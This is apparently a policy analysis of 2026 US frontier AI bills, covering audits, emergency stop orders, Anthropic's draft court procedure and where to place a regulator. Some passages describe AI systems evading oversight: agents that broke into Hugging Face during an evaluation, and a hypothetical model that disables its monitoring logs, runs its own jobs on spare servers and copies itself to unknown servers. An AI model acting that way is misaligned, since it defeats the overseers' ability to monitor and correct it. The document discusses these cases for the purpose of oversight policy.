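Developers can fairly complain that the top tier involves a lot of paperwork. In a normal year, a very large developer would face at least two IVO reports, each requiring a reply, a government filing and a publication. It would also publish the results of its compliance audit, submit four summaries of internal risks and renew its registration. That is at least 12 scheduled documents, not counting reports on new models and any incidents.

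The June draft had a single IVO check both compliance and the quality of the framework. The July bill requires the largest companies to have a yearly audit as well as the IVO's assessments, and some of this work overlaps. The bill doesn't seem to prevent one organization from doing both jobs, and the Under Secretary could reduce the duplication by accepting the same evidence for both.

The cost would still be small for the companies involved. A developer that barely reaches the top tier spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so compliance costs of $20 million a year would add 0.6 percent to that spending. Most AI companies would pay nothing because they don't train models this large. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for focusing on a "handful of companies" and leaving everyone else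 alone.

Security is a more serious concern than money. Every outsider with access to a company's systems adds a risk of leaks, and anyone who stole the weights of a model like Mythos 5 could do great harm. For yearly audits, the bill lets companies ban copying and require auditors to work on site. Similar rules would be reasonable for IVOs, as long as assessors could still run their own tests.

### The demand for government-set standards

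In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), twenty organizations and five individuals called for stricter requirements than those in the FRONTIER Act. They wanted binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The letter doesn't mention the House bill.

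The bill would meet the demand for compulsory audits, though critics could question the independence of an IVO chosen by the company it audits. It would not require an outside assessment before each deployment. It would partly meet the demand for standards, since the government would write the minimum requirements for frameworks, but companies would apparently still choose the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous.

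Under the approach the coalition wants, the Under Secretary might bar companies from releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and specify how to test for such help. The same limit would apply to every developer, whatever benefits it expected from its model. Officials could enforce the limit without proving that a company had broken its own promises.

Freedman's objection to fixed rules has some merit here, because tests go out of date quickly and a bad one could give false reassurance for years. But the bill already requires the Under Secretary to review the framework rules every year, and it could require the same for thresholds. The government could begin with the few dangers that evaluators can measure best, and leave the rest to the companies' frameworks and the IVOs until the tests improve.

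## Who could order a dangerous model to be stopped?

OpenAI's plan would never let CAISI block a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary, rather than a technical office, stop one. Section 8 of the bill's July House text covers "emergency orders" that suspend or restrict a frontier model. Anthropic has drafted a rival bill under which Commerce would have to persuade a judge first.

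### What the secretary must find

To issue a full order, the secretary must find that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and set out the facts and main reasons in writing. The risk must be that a single incident of a listed kind could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. One listed kind is a model "evading control" of its developer or user, but the secretary must also show how this could lead to harm on that scale.

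The bill's definition of an imminent risk may cover disasters that are not close. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a chance of disaster. A secretary could argue that the chance exists today, even if the disaster might be a year away. A company would answer that "imminent" must mean the harm is close. Congress should settle this in the definition, for example by requiring that the harm could happen before slower remedies took effect.

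The secretary must also prepare a technical assessment, but only after publishing relevant test methods. The bill doesn't require the secretary to publish any, so a secretary who never did could skip every assessment. A deadline for publishing the first methods would close this gap.

Before making the finding, the secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would read the incident reports and license the auditors. The secretary does not need the Under Secretary's agreement and could stop a model that the Under Secretary advised was safe. The bill never requires an order, so the secretary could also do nothing if the Under Secretary warned of a disaster.

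This is close to what happened with Fable 5 in June, when CAISI seems to have supplied measurements and others made the decision. The bill would add a written explanation, which would not have to mention the Under Secretary's advice. Including the advice would take almost no effort and would show Congress and the courts when a secretary had overruled the expert.

### Provisional and final orders

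The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which needs less evidence, and could then replace it with a final one.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination | The full written finding |
| Technical assessment | Not required | Required if the secretary has published relevant methods |
| What must come first | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | A provisional order still in force, and the end of any hearing |
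| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable any number of times on a new finding |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
| Review by a court | Constitutional claims only, until a final order follows | Yes |

Either order takes effect when the company receives it. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. If the company requests the hearing on day 10, the decision is due by day 40, which leaves the secretary five days to issue a final order. An earlier request shortens the process, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision.

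If Commerce had not decided by day 45, the provisional order would lapse, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. The deadline would put useful pressure on Commerce, but a dangerous model could go back into use because a hearing ran late. Letting a judge extend the order once, for two weeks, would be safer.

An order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order once the company meets those conditions, and must answer within 14 days any request to lift it. Under section 8, Anthropic would have had a description of the Fable 5 problem from the start.

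### What an order covers

The secretary could stop a model completely or restrict only certain users, uses or means of access. For Fable 5, an order might have blocked only some coding requests from unvetted users.

Orders could also apply to models that are still in development or used only by the company's own staff. A power limited to public releases would exclude these, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

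Unless the secretary makes an exception, an order also applies to:

- modified versions of the model, such as one that the company has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model;
- any model developed after the order that learns "in substantial part" from the stopped model's outputs, weights or internal workings.

Without the rule on modified versions, a company could adjust the weights slightly and keep using the model under a new name. As worded, the order's rule on later models would also cover a classifier that a developer trains on the stopped model's harmful answers so that it can recognize them. Such a classifier might be the best way to fix the problem, so the secretary should exempt this work in the order itself.

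An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. It could therefore do little about an open-weight model after release. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum elsewhere in the bill. A person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

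Every frontier developer would be subject to these orders, but only the largest would have a licensed auditor required to refer an imminent risk to the secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers would send incident reports to the Under Secretary, who would have no express duty to pass them on.

### What the company could contest

At the hearing, the secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the secretary picks the hearing officer, so the company would appeal to the department that had stopped its model.

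After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. The judge could overturn the order only if it was unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under that standard, courts ask whether an official considered the evidence and explained the decision rationally, not whether the decision was the best one.

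The weakest point is the provisional order. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review it until a final order followed. A secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without facing ordinary court review. The controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so an identical shutdown under section 8 could also have ended before such review was available.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary used an export-control letter for that purpose, the letter would be unenforceable and the company could sue immediately.

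An official could try to avoid this rule by giving a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets from foreign spies. The rule applies whenever catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the grounds, so a court could consider reasons the official didn't state. That would be hard if the official's letter, like the one to Anthropic, gave no details. Congress could require officials who restrict a frontier model under any law to state their reasons in writing.

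### Anthropic's draft, in which a judge decides

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, and the company confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text with an empty section for findings and penalty amounts still in brackets. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

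Anthropic's procedure would work as follows:

1. An outside evaluator, whom the developer may pay, examines the company and its models every 180 days. It must report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
2. Commerce prepares its own case and petitions the federal district court in Washington.
3. The judge decides whether to suspend the model, at first for 45 days.

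Anthropic's draft uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage as the FRONTIER Act. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model that helped someone make nerve gas could meet its test but apparently not the draft's.

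The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. This omission would make it easier for the developer to argue that the harms of stopping the model matter more. A sensible judge would still consider both, since Commerce must prove a catastrophic risk to win.

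Under the draft, no other federal department or official could suspend a model, and state legislatures and courts could not do so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He does consider the draft's provisions on company security and containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role as protection against abuse. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on suspensions by any other official. If export controls remained available, Commerce could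 avoid the judge by sending another letter like the one in June. If they didn't, the court would be the only way to stop a model, and how quickly it acted would matter even more.

### Corrective orders and other emergency powers

Trahan's November update to the FRONTIER Act adds orders to correct a problem, a useful middle option between a recommendation that a company may ignore and an order to switch off its model. These corrective orders would be most valuable if an official could issue them before a risk became imminent, and if the company had to comply while it appealed.

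Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act that also includes an emergency authority. The bill text mainly needs to settle who may use that authority, whether it covers models in internal use, and how soon a judge can review its use.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to a different department, Homeland Security, which could order emergency action. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill after the Hugging Face break-in. The department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The bill would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, which any stop order depends on.

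### A model that evades control inside its company

Suppose a very large developer uses an unreleased model to write most of its software. On May 1, an outside evaluator finds that the model has been turning off the logs that staff use to monitor it and running its own jobs on spare servers. The evaluator believes the model could soon attack other companies' systems and cause several billion dollars in damage. The developer thinks the behavior is a harmless bug and wants to keep using the model.

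Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, events could go like this:

1. May 4. The evaluator's 72 hours are up, and it refers the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary consults the Under Secretary and issues a provisional order the same day, explaining in writing why there is no time for notice. The company must stop using the model, except to study it on isolated computers.
2. May 14. The company asks for a hearing on the last possible day. It can challenge the evaluator's evidence, the estimate of damage and the scope of the order.
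3. June 13. The secretary must decide by this date, and rejects the challenge.
4. June 15. The secretary issues a final order, which lasts until September 13 unless renewed. The company can now sue, 42 days after it had to stop using the model.

The government can act within hours of the referral, based on a preliminary judgment. But if the secretary sides with the company on May 4, nobody else can order the model stopped. State attorneys general who had asked for such referrals would learn of the danger, but section 8 gives them no power to stop the model.

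Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours begin when the evaluator completes its assessment. An evaluator that found the problem early in a review ending on May 21 could therefore wait until May 24 to report it. If Commerce then took a week to prepare its petition and the judge took three days, the suspension would begin on June 3, 30 days later than under the FRONTIER Act, and the company could use the model in the meantime. If the evaluator reported the problem at once and a judge heard the case overnight, the difference might be only a day or two.

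The company could contest every claim before it had to stop the model. It would probably concede that the model had evaded some controls and dispute the rest. Switching off logs is much less serious than causing a billion dollars in damage, and Commerce would have to convince a judge that a model that had done the former could soon cause damage on that scale.

An official could issue a corrective order requiring the company to restore the logs, cut the model's access to spare servers and let the evaluator check the work. This fits the evidence better than either of the other responses, because the danger is plausible but uncertain. The official would need power over internal systems and the authority to act on less than proof of imminent catastrophe. The company should be able to propose another repair that works equally well, but it should have to restore the logs in the meantime.

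The SAFE AI Act's emergency authority would help only if it covered internal use, since there is no release of this model to block. The Act's sponsors should also decide whether an official could act on the evaluator's report alone, and set a deadline for a judge to hear the company's objections.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would decide whether to order a shutdown, after consulting the Department of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism could matter more than the choice of department, because a company could not fully obey any order if the model had copied itself to servers the company didn't know about.

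### The danger of acting too late

Mowshowitz thinks the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters can't be undone. This is the strongest reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act's procedure. A company can usually recover from wrongly losing the use of its model for a week, but it can't regain control of a model by winning a lawsuit.

Courts can act quickly. Cimino compares Anthropic's plan to the way courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replies that workplace-safety law lets the labor secretary get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer, which in practice is close to stopping the danger before hearing the employer's objections. Anthropic's draft would be much safer if it clearly gave Commerce the same option.

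Neither procedure helps if the government doesn't know about the danger. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator may be the government's only source of information inside the company. Under both bills, the company chooses that evaluator. A duty to report within 72 hours of first seeing a serious danger, as in the FRONTIER Act, is better than one that begins only after a long review.

### The danger of stopping a model by mistake

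Emergency orders will sometimes be wrong because officials must act on early evidence. Suppose a popular model is worth $50 million a day to its developer and users combined. Stopping it completely for 45 days would cost

45 × $50 million = $2.25 billion.

That is more than twice the minimum property damage that counts as a catastrophe. Even if officials were certain that the model would otherwise cause $1 billion in damage, a complete shutdown of that length would do more economic harm than it prevented. Officials should instead fix the flaw or restrict the dangerous use.

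The balance is very different for the worst dangers. This shutdown would be justified even if it removed only about a 1 in 4,400 chance of the $10 trillion epidemic in the earlier cost-benefit example. Such a small chance would be very hard to prove to a skeptical judge, so requiring clear proof could prevent a shutdown that was well worth its cost.

The best protection against mistakes is therefore to keep the first order short and narrow, without requiring certainty before it is issued. The FRONTIER Act allows partial orders and requires the secretary to lift any part that is no longer needed, but it doesn't require the first order to be the narrowest that would work. Anthropic's draft better protects companies from orders based on weak evidence, because a judge examines the evidence before anyone has to stop, but the public bears the risk while the judge decides.

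### The danger of political misuse

A secretary could also use an emergency order to punish a company that had angered the White House. Hashim describes Anthropic's draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from "a capricious executive branch". Anthropic has a conflict of interest, but its fear is reasonable after the summer's export controls.

The FRONTIER Act's main safeguards are written reasons, notice to four congressional committees within three days, and publication of final orders. These would make misuse easier to detect but would not end it quickly, because the secretary controls the hearing and no court can review the merits of a provisional order. Anthropic's draft offers stronger protection here, since federal judges don't depend on the administration for their jobs.

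Congress could combine the two by letting the secretary stop a model immediately for seven days and requiring a judge's approval to extend the stop. In the example, the model would stop on May 4 and the company would be in court by May 11 instead of June 15. The judge could accept incomplete evidence at first and ask for more before each extension. The judge should also see the Under Secretary's written advice, which would help a court without technical expertise and show whether the secretary had ignored it.

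Even this would not stop officials from misusing the power by threatening to use it. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after an informal request, and companies would have more reason to agree to such requests if the secretary could shut down their models the next day. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules apply only once the secretary issues an order, so a successful threat might leave no record. Officials should have to tell the same committees within three days whenever they ask a developer to delay or restrict a model.

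A secretary could also protect a favored company by ignoring a warning about its model. Neither section 8 of the FRONTIER Act nor the court procedure in Anthropic's draft lets anyone else intervene. A judge can't suspend a model unless Commerce files a petition. To discourage this, Congress could require the secretary to answer each evaluator's referral in writing within 48 hours and send the answer to the committees.

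## Should a standards body be the regulator?

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would let CAISI decide whether to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI's blueprint and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would give CAISI a larger role, and Congress would have to judge whether that role suits an office inside a standards agency. A regulator writes rules, checks whether companies follow them and penalizes those that don't. CAISI could help a great deal with technical rules, but it has never penalized anyone.

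### The case for giving CAISI the power

CAISI already has people who understand frontier models. Transformer reports that its staff have a reputation as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment. A new agency would have to recruit such people from companies that pay far more. CAISI also works with five developers, which have given it unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

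People who run tests are also likely to write better rules about them. Suppose a rule required identity checks on the users of any model that scored above 23 percent on ExploitBench. CAISI's two July scores for GLM-5.2 fall on either side of that line, so whether the rule covered the model would depend on which score was used. An evaluator would know to average several runs or add a margin for error, while a lawyer elsewhere in the Commerce Department might not learn of the problem until a company sued.

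Other agencies combine testing with regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out. It can also make manufacturers recall unsafe cars. But Congress created that agency to make roads safer, while NIST's main job is to help American industry through better measurement.

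### The case against

Companies may tell a regulator less than they would tell a standards body. A law could force a developer to hand over a model, but it couldn't make the developer's engineers volunteer their worries about a particular weakness. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report their own near misses, but many distrusted the program because the agency could also suspend their licenses. NASA took over the program in 1976 and has removed names from the reports before passing them on ever since. Anonymity would be much harder to arrange for AI because there are only about five frontier developers, so officials could often guess which one had sent a report.

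The events of 2026 suggest this worry is real but limited. OpenAI still helped CAISI test GPT-5.6 after Commerce shut down Fable 5, though it may have felt it had little choice.

Britain has relied on cooperation for longer. In October, the AI Security Institute stressed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to develop good practice with companies. This approach has helped it find many flaws. But the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had seen the approach at close range, did not think it was enough. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy.

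The second worry is that NIST could lose its reputation for neutrality. Companies and foreign governments adopt its standards partly because they think its only aim is a good standard. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the same CAISI director would write voluntary security guidelines and license auditors (Office of Rep. Trahan, *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*). Companies might then treat every voluntary guideline as a future license condition and argue over its wording.

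NIST has damaged its reputation before without enforcing anything. In 2006 it published a standard that included a random-number generator promoted by the NSA. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had built a backdoor into the generator, and NIST advised people to stop using it. The harm came from hidden influence. Rulemaking procedures make such influence somewhat harder because a regulator has to publish its proposals and answer objections. CAISI already works with the intelligence agencies, so it faces this risk whether or not it becomes a regulator.

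NIST has little experience of enforcement. It publishes technical requirements for gasoline pumps and grocery scales, but state and local officials inspect them and fine violators. An AI regulator would need investigators, hearing officers, and lawyers to defend its decisions in court. CAISI could hire them, but they would change the character of a small research office.

Commerce promotes the industry that CAISI would regulate. The department's mission, as quoted in Transformer, is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", which could conflict with delaying a profitable model. Commerce also runs a program to sell American AI abroad, and CAISI itself has orders to oppose foreign regulation of American technology. Congress should at least remove that duty from any office it asks to regulate AI at home.

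### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) shows how promoting an industry can weaken its regulation. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. A company needed one AEC license to build a reactor and another to operate it. The five commissioners who issued these licenses also paid for reactor research and wanted nuclear power to succeed. In 1961 the AEC separated its licensing staff from its promotional staff, but both groups still answered to the commissioners.

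The conflict became public in a dispute over emergency cooling, which floods a reactor's core if the normal water supply is lost. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, much of the emergency water failed to reach the simulated core. The licensing staff needed more safety research, but the division responsible for it cared more about developing a new type of reactor. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's cooling standards.

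Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that became part of the Energy Department three years later.

After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. Later critics complained instead that an agency responsible only for safety had made reactors too slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

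This history is a good argument against leaving the regulator under a secretary who promotes AI, but not against combining regulation with technical work. The 1974 law gave the NRC a research office because Congress, after the cooling dispute, wanted the regulator to have its own scientists.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. The AEC developed reactors and had spent years and large sums trying to make them succeed, while Commerce doesn't build frontier models. Nuclear plants also take years to build, which leaves time for long hearings, but a developer can train and release several models in that time.

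### NIST's program for encryption products

NIST already runs one program that works much like licensing. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST and the Canadian government started in 1995, checks the hardware and software that encrypt data. It works as follows:

1. A company pays an accredited private laboratory to test its product against a NIST standard. NIST also accredits the laboratories.
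2. The laboratory sends its report to the program's government staff, who review it and ask questions.
3. If the answers satisfy them, the staff issue a certificate. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use certified products.

The program shows that NIST can supervise private testers and make decisions that cost companies money. The purchasing rule gives companies a strong reason to seek a certificate, so NIST doesn't need to fine anyone.

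But the program is slow. Companies can pay for more laboratory work, while the number of government reviewers depends on NIST's budget. By the early 2020s many products waited more than a year for review. Suppose the staff can review 40 reports a year and receive 50. The backlog grows by 10 a year and reaches 40 after four years. A new report then has to wait

40 ÷ 40 = 1 year.

The delay can make systems less secure. If a company fixes a flaw in a certified product, the certificate may not cover the new version. A federal agency may then have to choose between a certified product with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. NIST has created a faster route for urgent fixes and issued interim certificates to shorten the queue.

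Certification also misses some problems. In 2017 researchers found that certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys so weak that an attacker could work out the secret key from the public one. Some of the affected products had passed validation under the NIST standard.

Both problems would be harder for an AI regulator. An encryption product does a few well-defined things, so NIST can list its requirements in advance, but nobody can list everything a frontier model should refuse to do, and two competent laboratories could disagree about the same model. A year's delay would also matter more. If the law made companies wait for review, it would keep useful models off the market, and under OpenAI's deadline rule companies would release them untested. The program is therefore better evidence for using accredited laboratories than for having a few officials review every report before release.

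### Voting machines

For voting machines, Congress let NIST advise but gave the final decision to the Election Assistance Commission, which it created in the Help America Vote Act of 2002 after the disputed 2000 presidential election. The commission has four seats, no more than two of them for members of the same party, and needs three votes to act.

NIST's director chairs a committee that drafts technical guidelines for voting machines, with research support from NIST's staff. The Election Assistance Commission collects public comments, decides whether to change the draft, and votes on it. NIST also evaluates test laboratories, but the commission accredits them and certifies the machines. A party or manufacturer that dislikes a decision can blame the commissioners and still trust NIST's measurements.

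This protected NIST's role but led to long delays. The technical committee delivered a major rewrite of the guidelines in 2007. The commission still had not adopted it by December 2010, when the commission lost its quorum and could not vote for about four years. It adopted a more limited update in 2015 and a full new version only in 2021. By then computer-security experts were complaining that the commission had weakened a draft ban on wireless parts, a change they could see because the earlier draft was public.

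Delays in the federal voting machine guidelines were easier to tolerate than delays in AI rules would be. Voting machines stay in use for a decade or more, and federal law doesn't require states to follow the guidelines, though many choose to rely on them. Congress could still have the standards body draft rules and someone else decide on them, but avoid the delays by giving the final decision to one official with a deadline. For example, CAISI could publish a draft rule on testing for biological weapons, and the official would have 90 days to adopt, change or reject it, with written reasons. If the official did nothing, the draft would take effect for six months. Companies would know who had made the decision, and the public could see where it departed from CAISI's advice.

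### Where could Congress put the regulator?

| Home | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | CAISI's testers already work there | Little experience of enforcement | Senator Cantwell, for writing standards |
| A separate office in Commerce | It could borrow CAISI's staff and the department's enforcement lawyers | The secretary also promotes AI | The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act |
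| The Energy Department | Nuclear expertise, classified laboratories and supercomputers | It works with AI companies as a partner | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal |
| An independent agency | No duty to promote the industry | It would take the longest to build | Blumenthal and Hawley, in an earlier framework |

Keeping CAISI in NIST would cause the least disruption. The AI Security and Innovation Act would keep it there, but the bill also calls for a study of moving the center to another Commerce office or making it a standalone agency within the department, according to Transformer. Some lawmakers discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department instead.

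NIST's scientific culture has not kept politics away from the center. Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two senior White House officials to help manage it in the spring of 2026, and in October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes both claims to The Information, a technology news site. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The move could also make the center's test results look like political decisions.

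A separate office in Commerce would partly address the conflict between promotion and regulation. The department did something similar in the 1980s, when it moved export controls out of the agency that promoted exports and into a separate bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security. But the bureau and the export promotion agency both still report to the commerce secretary, who has to weigh promotion against regulation.

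### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put a compulsory testing program in the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days to start testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to supply their code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused, or released a model without complying, would owe at least $1 million a day.

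The bill would forbid a company to release a model unless the company was complying with the program, but compliance apparently wouldn't require the model to pass. Suppose a developer hands over everything the department asks for, and the testers find that its model can help someone make a virus more dangerous. The developer would get a report on the risks but, according to Biometric Update's account, could apparently still release the model because it had taken part as required.

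The senators intended this program to be a first step. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and would then update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If testing suggested superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would also have to prepare options for dealing with it, including "potential nationalization".

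The Department of Energy is a sensible place to test for nuclear and other weapons risks, because its laboratories have security-cleared scientists and some of the world's most powerful computers. It is less clearly suited to judging whether a model deceives its developer or escapes from a test, where CAISI's staff have more relevant experience. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer, so it has promotional interests of its own. In a sense it always has, since it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's work on promoting nuclear power.

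In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, criticizes the bill for not covering training and internal use. It argues that without a duty to disclose, the government can't be sure what capabilities a company is creating before it releases them. Putting a different department in charge would not solve this.

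### An independent agency

In an earlier framework, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a different kind of regulator, an independent oversight body that would license AI companies, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would also have created a dedicated office, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power.

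An independent agency would have the clearest mission, because it would not also be trying to increase sales of American AI. Congress would still need to protect it from the White House, which is a separate legal problem. The agency would also take time to build, because CAISI could supply it with testers but no enforcement staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, began with experienced regulators from the Atomic Energy Commission.

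A new cabinet department would not be independent in this sense. Lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one in September 2026, in a bill that would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry, but its secretary would serve in the president's cabinet, as the commerce secretary does.

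A separate Commerce office seems the most practical choice for a first law, because it could start work with CAISI's help while Congress decided where to put it permanently. The AEC's history suggests that Congress should not leave the office in Commerce indefinitely. The law could require outside reviewers to assess after three years whether the secretary's promotional work had affected the regulator's decisions.

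### The Under Secretary and the Office of AI Security

The FRONTIER Act already takes this approach, but its July text gives very few details about the new office. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote. That is unusual for an under secretary, and it would let a secretary choose a loyal but unqualified candidate without a public hearing.

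The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives CAISI no technical role, though the Under Secretary could ask it for help. The Under Secretary would also set up panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks to advise on auditors' licenses. But a new Under Secretary with no laboratory would depend heavily on the auditors' own accounts of their methods, and would struggle to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one without running some of the same tests.

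Trahan's November revisions would replace this arrangement with an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. This is an improvement because it answers the complaint in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* and lets senators question the candidate in public. But an assistant secretary normally ranks below an under secretary such as the head of BIS, which could matter if the two offices disagree. Confirmation can also take months, so the law should specify who runs the office in the meantime.

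Creating a new office leaves open who does the testing. If the bill's final text leaves CAISI out, the government could have two groups of AI experts in one department, one with legal powers and the other with most of the technical knowledge. The Office of AI Security might then try to hire CAISI's best people, which would weaken the center without giving the regulator a complete testing team.

A better arrangement would make CAISI the office's laboratory. CAISI would develop the test methods, repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, and publish its technical advice on proposed rules. The assistant secretary would make the final decisions and explain any that departed from that advice. For example, if an auditor approved a model's biology safeguards, CAISI could try to break them on its own computers. If it succeeded, the assistant secretary would decide whether to order another assessment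 or suspend the auditor's license.

Even if another agency were the regulator, companies would still have some reason to be less candid with CAISI, because they would know its findings could reach that agency. Congress could help by letting developers discuss unfinished work with CAISI in confidence, with exceptions for serious dangers and for incidents they must report anyway.

### Cantwell's framework

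Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give NIST a stronger role. Her framework of October 7, 2026 calls for "clear, transparent, enforceable safety standards" that NIST would develop with other agencies. Companies could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor, rather than NIST, would in effect decide whether a model was ready.

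The proposal is a big change from the bill that she and Todd Young introduced in February, which relies on voluntary standards. It would also go further than the FRONTIER Act, whose auditors would not have to approve a model before release. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated improvement and agents that escape from secure tests, with specialized rules for open-source models.

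The government and outside groups would share the testing. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said national security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Government testing makes sense for weapons, because a good test may need classified information. For deception and escape, the government would still need its own experts to judge the private testers' work.

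The framework does not settle who would enforce the standards. The aide told Roll Call that this would be worked out in discussions over a bill and that penalties could be civil or criminal. If an auditor refused to approve a model and the company released it anyway, NIST could confirm that the model failed the standard, but another official would have to take the company to court or order it to withdraw the model. Cantwell could follow the voting-machine system by leaving the measurements to NIST and naming a separate official to enforce the standards.

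NIST would have to get used to writing binding rules. It usually develops its voluntary standards through long discussions with industry, and a company that dislikes one can ignore it. If a NIST standard prevented a company from releasing a model, the company would have a strong reason to challenge that standard in court.

### An unsigned paper from November

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper from November, would put no single agency in charge. It names no author or organization. Its appeals to courage and to protecting "the American people" sound more like a political office than a research group, but do not establish who wrote it.

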